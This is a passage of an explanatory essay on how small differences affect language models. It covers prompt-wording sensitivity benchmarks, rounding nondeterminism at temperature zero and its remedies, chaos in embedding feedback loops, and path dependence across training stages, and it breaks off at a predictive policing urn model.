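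Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates, and scored the replies both rigidly and with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the second model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

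Using a language model as the judge isn't essential. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a conventional program that recognises equivalent formulas, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. They also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and these marks closely matched the judge's.

When humans marked the answers, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but it also means that whether the model was right depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the proportion was nearly half. The criticism therefore holds for average accuracy, where most of the sensitivity in these tests was an artifact of the scoring, but individual answers do depend on the wording.

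### What newer models do

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that small changes to the input still lowered the accuracy of larger and newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Among word-level changes, such as typos or extra spaces, the most damaging kind lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5.

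These figures take the worst kind of change on each benchmark, so a typical typo does less harm. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Each version of a question had only one run, so the results include some variation that would have occurred even with identical input. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Both commercial models date from 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, nearly all of them from the second half of 2026. Its benchmark has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout. More than half the questions include a picture. One, for example, asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers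 used the results to calculate how often it would succeed under increasingly strict requirements.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

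The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Some of this drop is expected because the measure requires more correct answers. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time if its failures were independent. If it always passed or always failed a given question, it would get all four variants right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The best models are much closer to 89%, so most of their failures recur on the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy hardly falls when it has to answer the same question correctly four times. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

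Failure on one question was a poor predictor of failure on its close variants. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, they were usually all on the same question. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. When a failure recurs across runs and across models from different companies, something in the question is causing it.

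These results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The variants can also have different correct answers, so some may be harder than others, particularly where the picture is harder to read. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. People answered only the original questions, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time, so we don't know how many would answer 16 in a row correctly.

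More reasoning seems to help mainly with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at greater length, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. Romanou and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, where step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss caused by word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38.

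Some other tests from 2026 found little or no sensitivity to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes dilemmas such as whether to attend first to a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of these prompts did not reliably change the choices of four models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models always gave the same answer when a question about values was reworded, while people did so about 85% of the time. This is too consistent for researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. However, reversing the order of the options in a question about politics moved the answers of one of the models, Mistral, by 10.6 points, compared with 4.4 for people.

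At the other extreme, *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports that neutral rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 1.2% to 100%. With one wording the model passed almost every case on to someone else, and with another it approved them all. Its accuracy was close to guessing throughout, so the wording only changed its default answer.

A model is probably most sensitive where it is least able to do the task. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which covers 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable. This could be because good prompts move the model's scores further from the decision boundary, although accuracy near 100% also has less room to vary. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as a well-documented problem, but one of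 its most striking examples, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from a version of Llama 2, released in 2023.

### Whether one steep step is a butterfly effect

A single pass through a model fits Lorenz's idea poorly. In a chaotic process, halving the disturbance delays the full effect slightly. In the linear example, halving ε halves the change in the score, as in an ill-conditioned calculation. The answer changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but if a change to the input is barely large enough to cross the boundary, half that change leaves the answer the same.

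A carefully chosen change can affect an image classifier hundreds of times more than a random change of the same size. The butterfly metaphor also fails here, because Lorenz argued that no flap of a butterfly's wings matters more than any other.

In a deep network, a difference can grow from layer to layer, as it can from step to step in a repeated process. The number of layers is fixed, and the Lipschitz constant limits the total growth in a single pass. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so the difference can keep growing over a long text.

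## How rounding differences change the text a model writes

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model selects tokens, and at zero the program always selects the most probable one. The differences come from rounding errors like those that make training runs diverge, but here the weights stay the same.

### Sums that depend on grouping

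Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so a total can depend on which numbers they add first. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds it to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1.00 and the second makes 0.008. Their sum is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

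*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a short program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero. A large language model performs billions of additions for each token, usually in a 16-bit format. One common format, BF16, keeps only two or three significant digits.

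### Why other people's requests matter

The results of the operations a language model uses to generate text depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the popular explanation that results vary because the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they arrive. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. The operations needed to generate text don't depend on which processor finishes first either.

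Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip with two processors that adds up rows of four numbers. If there is one row, the chip splits it between the processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, the chip gives each processor whole rows because that is faster, and calculates each sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. These two groupings gave 1.01 and 1.00 in the example above.

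The number of other requests a server is handling affects how it groups the numbers in each sum, and users can neither see nor control this. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, even though the server doesn't mix one user's text into another's calculation.

### How a near-tie flips

In the last step of each pass, the model gives every possible token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. Rounding shifts each score a little. If token A is ahead, token B overtakes it only when

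shift in B's score − shift in A's score > A's lead over B

as Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Most of the time A's lead is far too large for this to happen.

The table gives an invented example of a flip. BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so it rounds every score in that range to the nearest multiple. The midpoint between 20 and 20.125 is 20.0625.

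| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A's score before final rounding | 20.07 | 20.06 |
| B's score before final rounding | 20.05 | 20.07 |
| A's stored score | 20.125 | 20.000 |
| B's stored score | 20.000 | 20.125 |

If A and B are the only plausible tokens, A's probability falls slightly, from 53% to 47%, but at temperature zero the program selects A in the first run and B in the second. If A's score had been 22, the same small shifts would not have changed which token it selected.

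*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities correspond to a score difference of 0.125 in the first run and almost none in the second. A single rounding step in one score would be enough to explain the change.

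Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps about one more decimal digit. They gave 100 school mathematics problems to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and the two formats produced different texts for 59 of them. At the point where the texts split, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in 30 of the 59 cases. The rounding errors accumulated in the model were about as large for texts that stayed the same as for texts that split, so the leading token's margin over the second mattered more than the size of the error.

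After a flip, every later token depends on a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in batches of changing size. Typically, the two versions of an answer shared hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost none between the first difference and the second. This measure probably exaggerates how much the content changed, because an extra word in one version shifts all its later tokens by one place, so they no longer match even if the rest of the sentence is the same.

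### One prompt, a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are correct. Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

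The remedy is to make every operation batch-invariant, meaning that it groups each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model runs more slowly, however, because the chip can no longer use the fastest grouping for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

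Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version as building on the Thinking Machines work. Gond and colleagues found that the method could slow down a shared server. With 11 requests running, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and the rate fell to 415.

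Their alternative is to generate text as usual and check it afterwards. The program recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so the sums are always grouped the same way. If a token doesn't match, the program goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. Requests that don't have to be repeatable can skip the check.

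Zhao and colleagues instead fill every batch with dummy entries until it reaches a fixed size. With the size fixed, a request's result no longer depends on the other requests in the batch, because most operations treat all positions in a batch alike. In one test with 32 requests, producing the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with the fixed batch size. The answers are repeatable only with the same hardware, software and number format.

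Developers also want identical results for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Usually one program runs the model to write the answers and another calculates the updates. If the two programs round differently, the second trains a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In a Thinking Machines Lab training run that didn't correct for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly, and also when a standard correction accounted for the mismatch.

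### More digits

A more direct remedy is to calculate with more digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. On MATH500, a collection of mathematics problems, over 90% of its responses differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

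The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the BF16 set-ups and zero across the FP32 ones. The BF16 figure is about as high as independent random variation in the answers could produce, since the standard deviation would be 9.1 points if each answer had a 50% chance of being correct. The 9.15-point estimate is imprecise because it comes from 12 set-ups and each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

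Two models that don't reason at length varied by less than two points on AIME'24. Long reasoning contains more near-ties between the two most likely tokens because it has more tokens, and in the reasoning models those two tokens often had almost the same probability.

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing responses below 3.4%.

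Du and colleagues recalculated only the final scores in FP32, and only when the highest score led by less than 0.001. For TinyLlama, this raised the share of texts that were identical in both 16-bit formats from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The method stopped helping when the server handled eight or more requests together, because the errors from earlier in the model were then too large.

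### Inside the model before the texts split

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They left the words of a prompt unchanged but added a tiny random perturbation to the numbers that represent those words. Then they let the model write at temperature zero and compared its internal state at each token with the state in a run that had either no perturbation or a different one.

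In about 90% of pairs, the texts were the same at first. While they matched, the gap between the internal states stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then the two runs produced different tokens, and the gap jumped. It soon stopped growing, as it would for two unrelated texts.

The researchers also measured how each part of the transformer affects a small difference. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can both amplify it. Normalisation layers, which rescale the internal state to a standard size, reduce it. Residual connections carry it forward by adding each block's input to its output. Across the whole network, a small difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers.

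In the middle layers, the gap was almost exactly proportional to the original perturbation, which is how an ill-conditioned calculation behaves. This fits the earlier conclusion that a single pass through a model is not chaotic.

Jaca and colleagues then limited how many tokens attention could look back on. When each token could use only itself, the texts never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window while the two texts were still identical. With a long window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts eventually diverged. A disturbance evidently has to remain available to the model until a near-tie occurs.

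They could not give a robust global Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a tiny difference. The difference grew in jumps, so an exponential curve fitted the data poorly, and it reached its ceiling too soon for a long measurement. They attribute the difficulty to tokens being discrete and recommend counting how many tokens pass before two texts first differ.

Other researchers have measured how differences grow from layer to layer instead of from token to token. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Leng and colleagues use what they call quasi-Lyapunov exponents to divide a model into regions where differences grow and regions where they shrink. These exponents can't establish chaos, because each layer has its own weights. A pass through the network is therefore a short series of different operations rather than one operation repeated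 many times.

According to Jaca and colleagues, Tomihari and Karakida found in 2025 that normalisation keeps the largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. Physicists call this the edge of chaos, the boundary between systems where small differences die out and those where they grow. Signals can travel far there without fading or exploding, which may be useful in a deep network. Jaca and colleagues believe that language models operate near this edge, but an exponent close to zero is weak evidence for chaos.

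### A feedback loop that can be chaotic

A modified form of generation gives a clearer case of chaos. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the step that selects a token. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Jones averaged all the embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and used the result as the next input. Each new input replaced the previous one, while the prompt before it stayed the same. The loop therefore repeats one fixed operation on a list of numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

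For a tiny difference between two inputs, one step of the loop multiplies it by

(1/T) × C × J

where T is the temperature. J describes how strongly the network's final internal state responds to its input. C describes how spread out the embeddings of the competing tokens are. It is large when several very different tokens are plausible, since a small change in their probabilities then moves the average a long way. When one token has nearly all the probability, C is close to zero.

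At a high temperature, 1/T is small and differences shrink. At a low temperature, 1/T is large, but one token usually dominates and C shrinks faster than 1/T grows. Chaos should therefore appear at temperatures in between. In four long scans, Jones found one band of chaos per model, at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, with stretches of repetition inside it. Eleven of the 14 ordinary models in a wider search became chaotic at some temperature.

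Jones also pushed the models' internal states in a fixed direction, a technique called steering. Small changes in the strength of the push could switch a loop between chaos and repetition. In the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, some settings settled into repeating "is it" for ever. At one chaotic setting, the loop alternated irregularly between paragraphs that began "The question" and "The existence". (The loop doesn't select words, so these are the most probable tokens at each step.)

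In the experiment most relevant to rounding, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating settings of this model twice each from the same start, changing only the batch layout. By the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the text differed between the two runs for 173 of the chaotic settings and seven of the repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. When Jones also kept the layout fixed, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit.

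The experiment used 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than what commercial servers normally use. In BF16, nearly all the loops, including the repeating ones, separated within one or two steps. The rounding errors were evidently too large for a stable loop to absorb.

Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system from the loop, because it feeds back one definite token instead of an average and its context grows with every step. He does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic, and one of his tests suggests that we can learn little about it from the loop. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a model was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts that made its loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared after he allowed for how hard the problems were.

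### Whether ordinary text generation is chaotic

Chaos requires a deterministic process, so generation with random sampling doesn't qualify unless we treat the random numbers as fixed. Generation at temperature zero is deterministic if the arithmetic is always grouped the same way, but it still doesn't fit the rest of the definition of chaos well.

The fact that a language model would eventually repeat itself is a weak argument against calling its behaviour chaotic. Tokens are discrete, so only a finite number of different texts can fit in a fixed context length, and a model writing forever at temperature zero would eventually return to one of them and repeat what followed. But that number can be enormous. With 152,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,182 different texts. Lorenz's computer also had a finite number of possible states, and his weather model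 is still considered chaotic.

A growing context causes a different problem, because the full text gets longer at every step and so never returns to an earlier state, even if the model writes the same sentence over and over. The requirement that a chaotic process never repeats therefore does little to separate chaotic writing from repetitive writing. Answers also end, which causes the same difficulty as it does for training runs.

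It is more useful to check whether a smaller disturbance merely delays the separation, as it would in a chaotic process. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If differences grew during generation at a rate of 0.3 per token, a fairly low rate for Jones's chaotic loops in mid-sized models, the extra precision would delay the split by

ln(65,536) / 0.3 ≈ 37 tokens

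In the MATH500 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the share of responses that differed fell from over 90% to 2.2%. This is a larger drop than expected, because a reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens, and at that length nearly all of its responses would be expected to still differ.

Near-ties explain this better, because smaller rounding errors can flip only closer ties, which are rarer. If the top token's small leads over the runner-up are about equally common at every size, halving the error should roughly double the average wait for a flip instead of adding a few tokens to it. Near-ties also fit the long stretches in which Jaca and colleagues saw no growth. Some growth may still occur in the numbers a model keeps from earlier tokens, but it can't be fast and steady in most texts.

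Ordinary generation at temperature zero is sensitive to tiny differences, but it isn't chaotic in the usual sense. Most rounding errors disappear when the program selects a token, because they don't change the selection and the next step starts from the same token. Occasionally two tokens are nearly tied and an error changes which one the program selects, and a different token is already a large change.

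### Whether different wording means different answers

A different text can still contain the same answer. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, write short programs in both 16-bit formats. The two texts were identical in only 26.2% of cases, but in 97.6% of cases both programs passed the tests or both failed.

The table compares this result with others on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues changed the number format, and Jones changed the batch layout.

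| Model and task | Accuracy | What was compared | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | about 50% | pass or fail | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 27–28% | right or wrong | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 66% | right or wrong | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 89% | final answer | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Soft Thinking, mathematics | 22–30% | final answer | 21% |

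In the second row, nine of the 100 problems were solved only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Accuracy therefore differed by one point between the two formats, though 19 results changed. Models trained with different random seeds likewise have similar average results but differ on individual cases.

The last two rows concern the same model. Soft Thinking is a published method that feeds back averaged embeddings during reasoning, much as Jones's loop does. The averaging probably didn't cause the instability, because 17.6% of the answers still changed when Jones fed back only the most probable token. Both versions seem to have been unstable mainly because the method worked badly with this model. When a model is close to guessing, no answer is much more probable than the others, so a rounding error can easily change which one it gives. Many of these changes don't affect the score, because one wrong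 answer replaces another. With Soft Thinking, only 6.2% of the problems switched between right and wrong.

Jones also tested three reasoning models that answered between 74% and 90% of the problems correctly. With ordinary random sampling and fixed random numbers, the batch layout changed between 10.2% and 21.5% of their final answers. All 132 changes occurred on problems where a model had reached its limit on reasoning or answer length in at least one run. In the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits, no answers changed. With a higher limit, the batch layout still changed 17.2% of one model's answers on a smaller set of problems. The rounding error had altered how long the model reasoned, and so whether it finished within the limit.

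## Path dependence in systems that keep learning

Early accidents can change where a system ends up, even if small differences don't grow exponentially as they do in chaotic systems. This path dependence matters most for systems that keep learning after release, because their outputs can shape the data they learn from.

The concept of path dependence comes from economic history. The economist Paul David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calls a random process path-dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes changes with its history. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, adds that history can affect the next outcome without affecting the long-run distribution. For example, if two parties take turns at the top of a ballot, this year's order depends on last year's, but in the long run each party is on top half the time.

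Page also cites a theorem that a process's long-run distribution doesn't depend on its history if the process has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other. Anyone who claims that history matters in the long run must therefore show that one of these conditions fails.

### The Pólya urn

The standard example is the urn described earlier, named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. After 99 draws, for example, each total from 0 to 99 reds has a probability of 1%. The final share of red is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere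 between 0 and 1.

At the start, the final share of red balls could be anything, but it soon becomes predictable. If an urn holds N balls and a share p of them are red, the final share averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(N + 1)). The table shows this for an urn that is 70% red.

| Balls in the urn | Standard deviation of the final share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |
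| 1,000 | 1.4 points |

In an urn of 100 balls, replacing one red ball with a blue one lowers the expected final share of red by one percentage point. This effect stays the same size over time, whereas in a chaotic process it would grow.

The order of the draws does not matter in this urn. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same balls as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. Page therefore calls the urn "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path-dependent", which he reserves for processes in which the order matters. The urn is still path-dependent by David's wider definition.

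Some feedback has no lasting effect. If each ball drawn from the urn goes back with one of the opposite colour, every draw still influences the next, but the share of red always settles at one half, whatever the early draws were.

### Early training that later training can't undo

Some early training data permanently limits what a network can learn. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more each time. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched the accuracy of one trained only on sharp pictures, and it made up to three times as many errors. A blur lasting only 40 epochs did the most damage early in training, at around epoch 30, and little or none later on.

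Biologists call such a window a critical period. For example, kittens that can't see through one eye early in life can have permanently poor vision in that eye.

The kind of disturbance mattered as much as the timing. The network soon recovered from training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels once the data returned to normal. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures contain no fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about real pictures. Forty epochs of blurred pictures are a large change to the training data, so although critical periods show that timing matters, they don't show that tiny causes have large effects.

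*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes the same behaviour in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In these networks, the effect depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data. The timing of a critical period is harder to predict. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), earlier studies had established that these periods come early in training but had not identified the exact epoch.

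A less drastic start can also have a lasting effect. When new data arrive, a warm start saves time by continuing from the old weights instead of new random ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of their CIFAR-10 training data and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the start, although both fitted the training data equally well. Even a few epochs on the first half reduced accuracy somewhat.

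A linear classifier, whose loss has only one valley, lost little from a warm start, with 39.6% against 40.5%. Ash and Adams also found a simple remedy for deep networks, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they set

new w = λ × old w + a little random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. This erases part of the network's history but keeps enough of it to save time.

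Repeating this kind of update many times can leave a network barely able to learn. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet picture. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse, although the tasks were no harder.

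In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes from CIFAR-100 and then added five more at a time. At first the network benefited from its earlier training. After 40 classes it fell behind networks trained from scratch on the same pictures, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate. Many of its neurons had become almost permanently inactive. Repeatedly resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used neurons to random weights worked best, and prevented the loss of accuracy altogether.

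Larger language models seem to lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million weights learned it less well straight after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, first improved by more than 1.5% but eventually declined too.

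The decline also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause. The researchers expect even large models to lose plasticity eventually, but they are extrapolating, since commercial models are far larger than any they tested. Starting again isn't a good alternative for language models, because *FIRE* (2026) reports that resetting all the weights erased what the model knew, and that this loss outweighed the benefit of restoring its ability to learn.

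### The order of fine-tuning stages

Swapping two stages of training can change the result, because the second stage starts from weights that the first has already moved. Suppose that stages A and B each take one small step on a single weight. If g is the slope of a stage's loss at the starting point and h its curvature, then

(w after A, then B) − (w after B, then A) ≈ η² × (h_B × g_A − h_A × g_B)

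For example, let A have the loss (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1, and B the loss (w + 1)²/2, which is lowest at −1. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient step on A followed by one on B gives −0.01, and the reverse order gives 0.01, so the later stage has slightly more influence. Halving the learning rate reduces the difference between the two results to a quarter of its size. If training then continues on both losses together, w returns to 0 from either side, and the effect of the order disappears.

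*Commutator Memory* (2026) studies this difference in language models. Swapping the two sources of training data reverses the sign of the difference, as in the example. The difference mostly affects the model's predictions on a few tokens, which can be estimated in advance for small steps.

The order of training stages can have larger effects when the stages use different methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two social groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They always began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then applied DPO and GRPO in either order. DPO trains the model to prefer one given answer to another, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers.

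All the models exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the training data. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last and considerably stronger when DPO did. The researchers think that DPO makes the model so confident that its answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO little to compare. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation for order effects in reinforcement learning. A model that trains on its own answers gets different training data if an earlier stage has changed how it answers.

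The opinion experiments also provide some of the best evidence that later training can erase the effects of earlier training, though whether it did so depended largely on the last training method. Liu and colleagues prepared eleven copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with views that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions made every copy neutral. A round of DPO on an even mix left their views close to where they had started, and for some copies no mix restored neutrality when the training included GRPO.

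The effects of a difference in training history sometimes appear only later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages or text about handling harmful requests, then fine-tuned all six identically. At that point, the copies differed by only about one percentage point in how often they refused harmful requests, followed instructions and answered test questions correctly.

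The researchers then put all the copies through the same round of DPO, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web pages, but by only 24.0 in the one trained on safety text. The gap was consistent across three seeds, so it is a directed effect. The protection disappeared when web text followed the safety text. The effect also shrank to almost nothing when the 500 million tokens came after about 4 trillion others, so a developer of a heavily trained model would probably need much more safety text.

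The order of training doesn't always matter. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) describes a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model fine-tuned on question answering and summarising in three orders. The scores differed by at most 0.2 points. The method gives each stage its own small set of extra weights, so a later stage can't overwrite an earlier one.

### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers disagree about how much early training determines what a model becomes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. With high path dependence, small changes to the training process can alter how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations. With low path dependence, the data and the type of network largely determine the result, whichever route training takes. The table shows the paper's predictions for each case.

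| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a test halfway through training predict the finished model? | Usually | Often not, because later changes can replace early structure |
| Do early interventions last? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Do laboratories with similar methods get similar models? | Only if they copy the details closely | Yes |

Their definition covers any sensitivity to the details of training, so it includes chaotic divergence as well as the lasting effects described here. Another forum post, *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, introduces path dependence as the "butterfly effect" for machine learning models. The difference between chaotic divergence and lasting effects matters for the table. If a rounding error can still change a model's behaviour late in training, behaviour varies between runs, as expected under high path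 dependence, but a test halfway through doesn't predict the final result.

Hebbar and Hubinger don't say which extreme is closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that the properties they group together could vary separately. In the comments on their post, one reader expected almost no path dependence in most current networks, because results replicate so well. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning often gives very different results with different seeds.

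Experiments with repeated training runs suggest that the degree of path dependence varies with what we measure. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had nearly the same benchmark scores, as we would expect if path dependence were low, but they differed widely on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that path dependence also varies with the training method, which developers can choose.

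### Predictive policing as an urn

After release, a system's decisions can affect which data it receives. Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send officers, and those officers then record more crime wherever they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, a city has two areas and one officer. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and blue for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, and adds another of the same colour if there is a crime to record.

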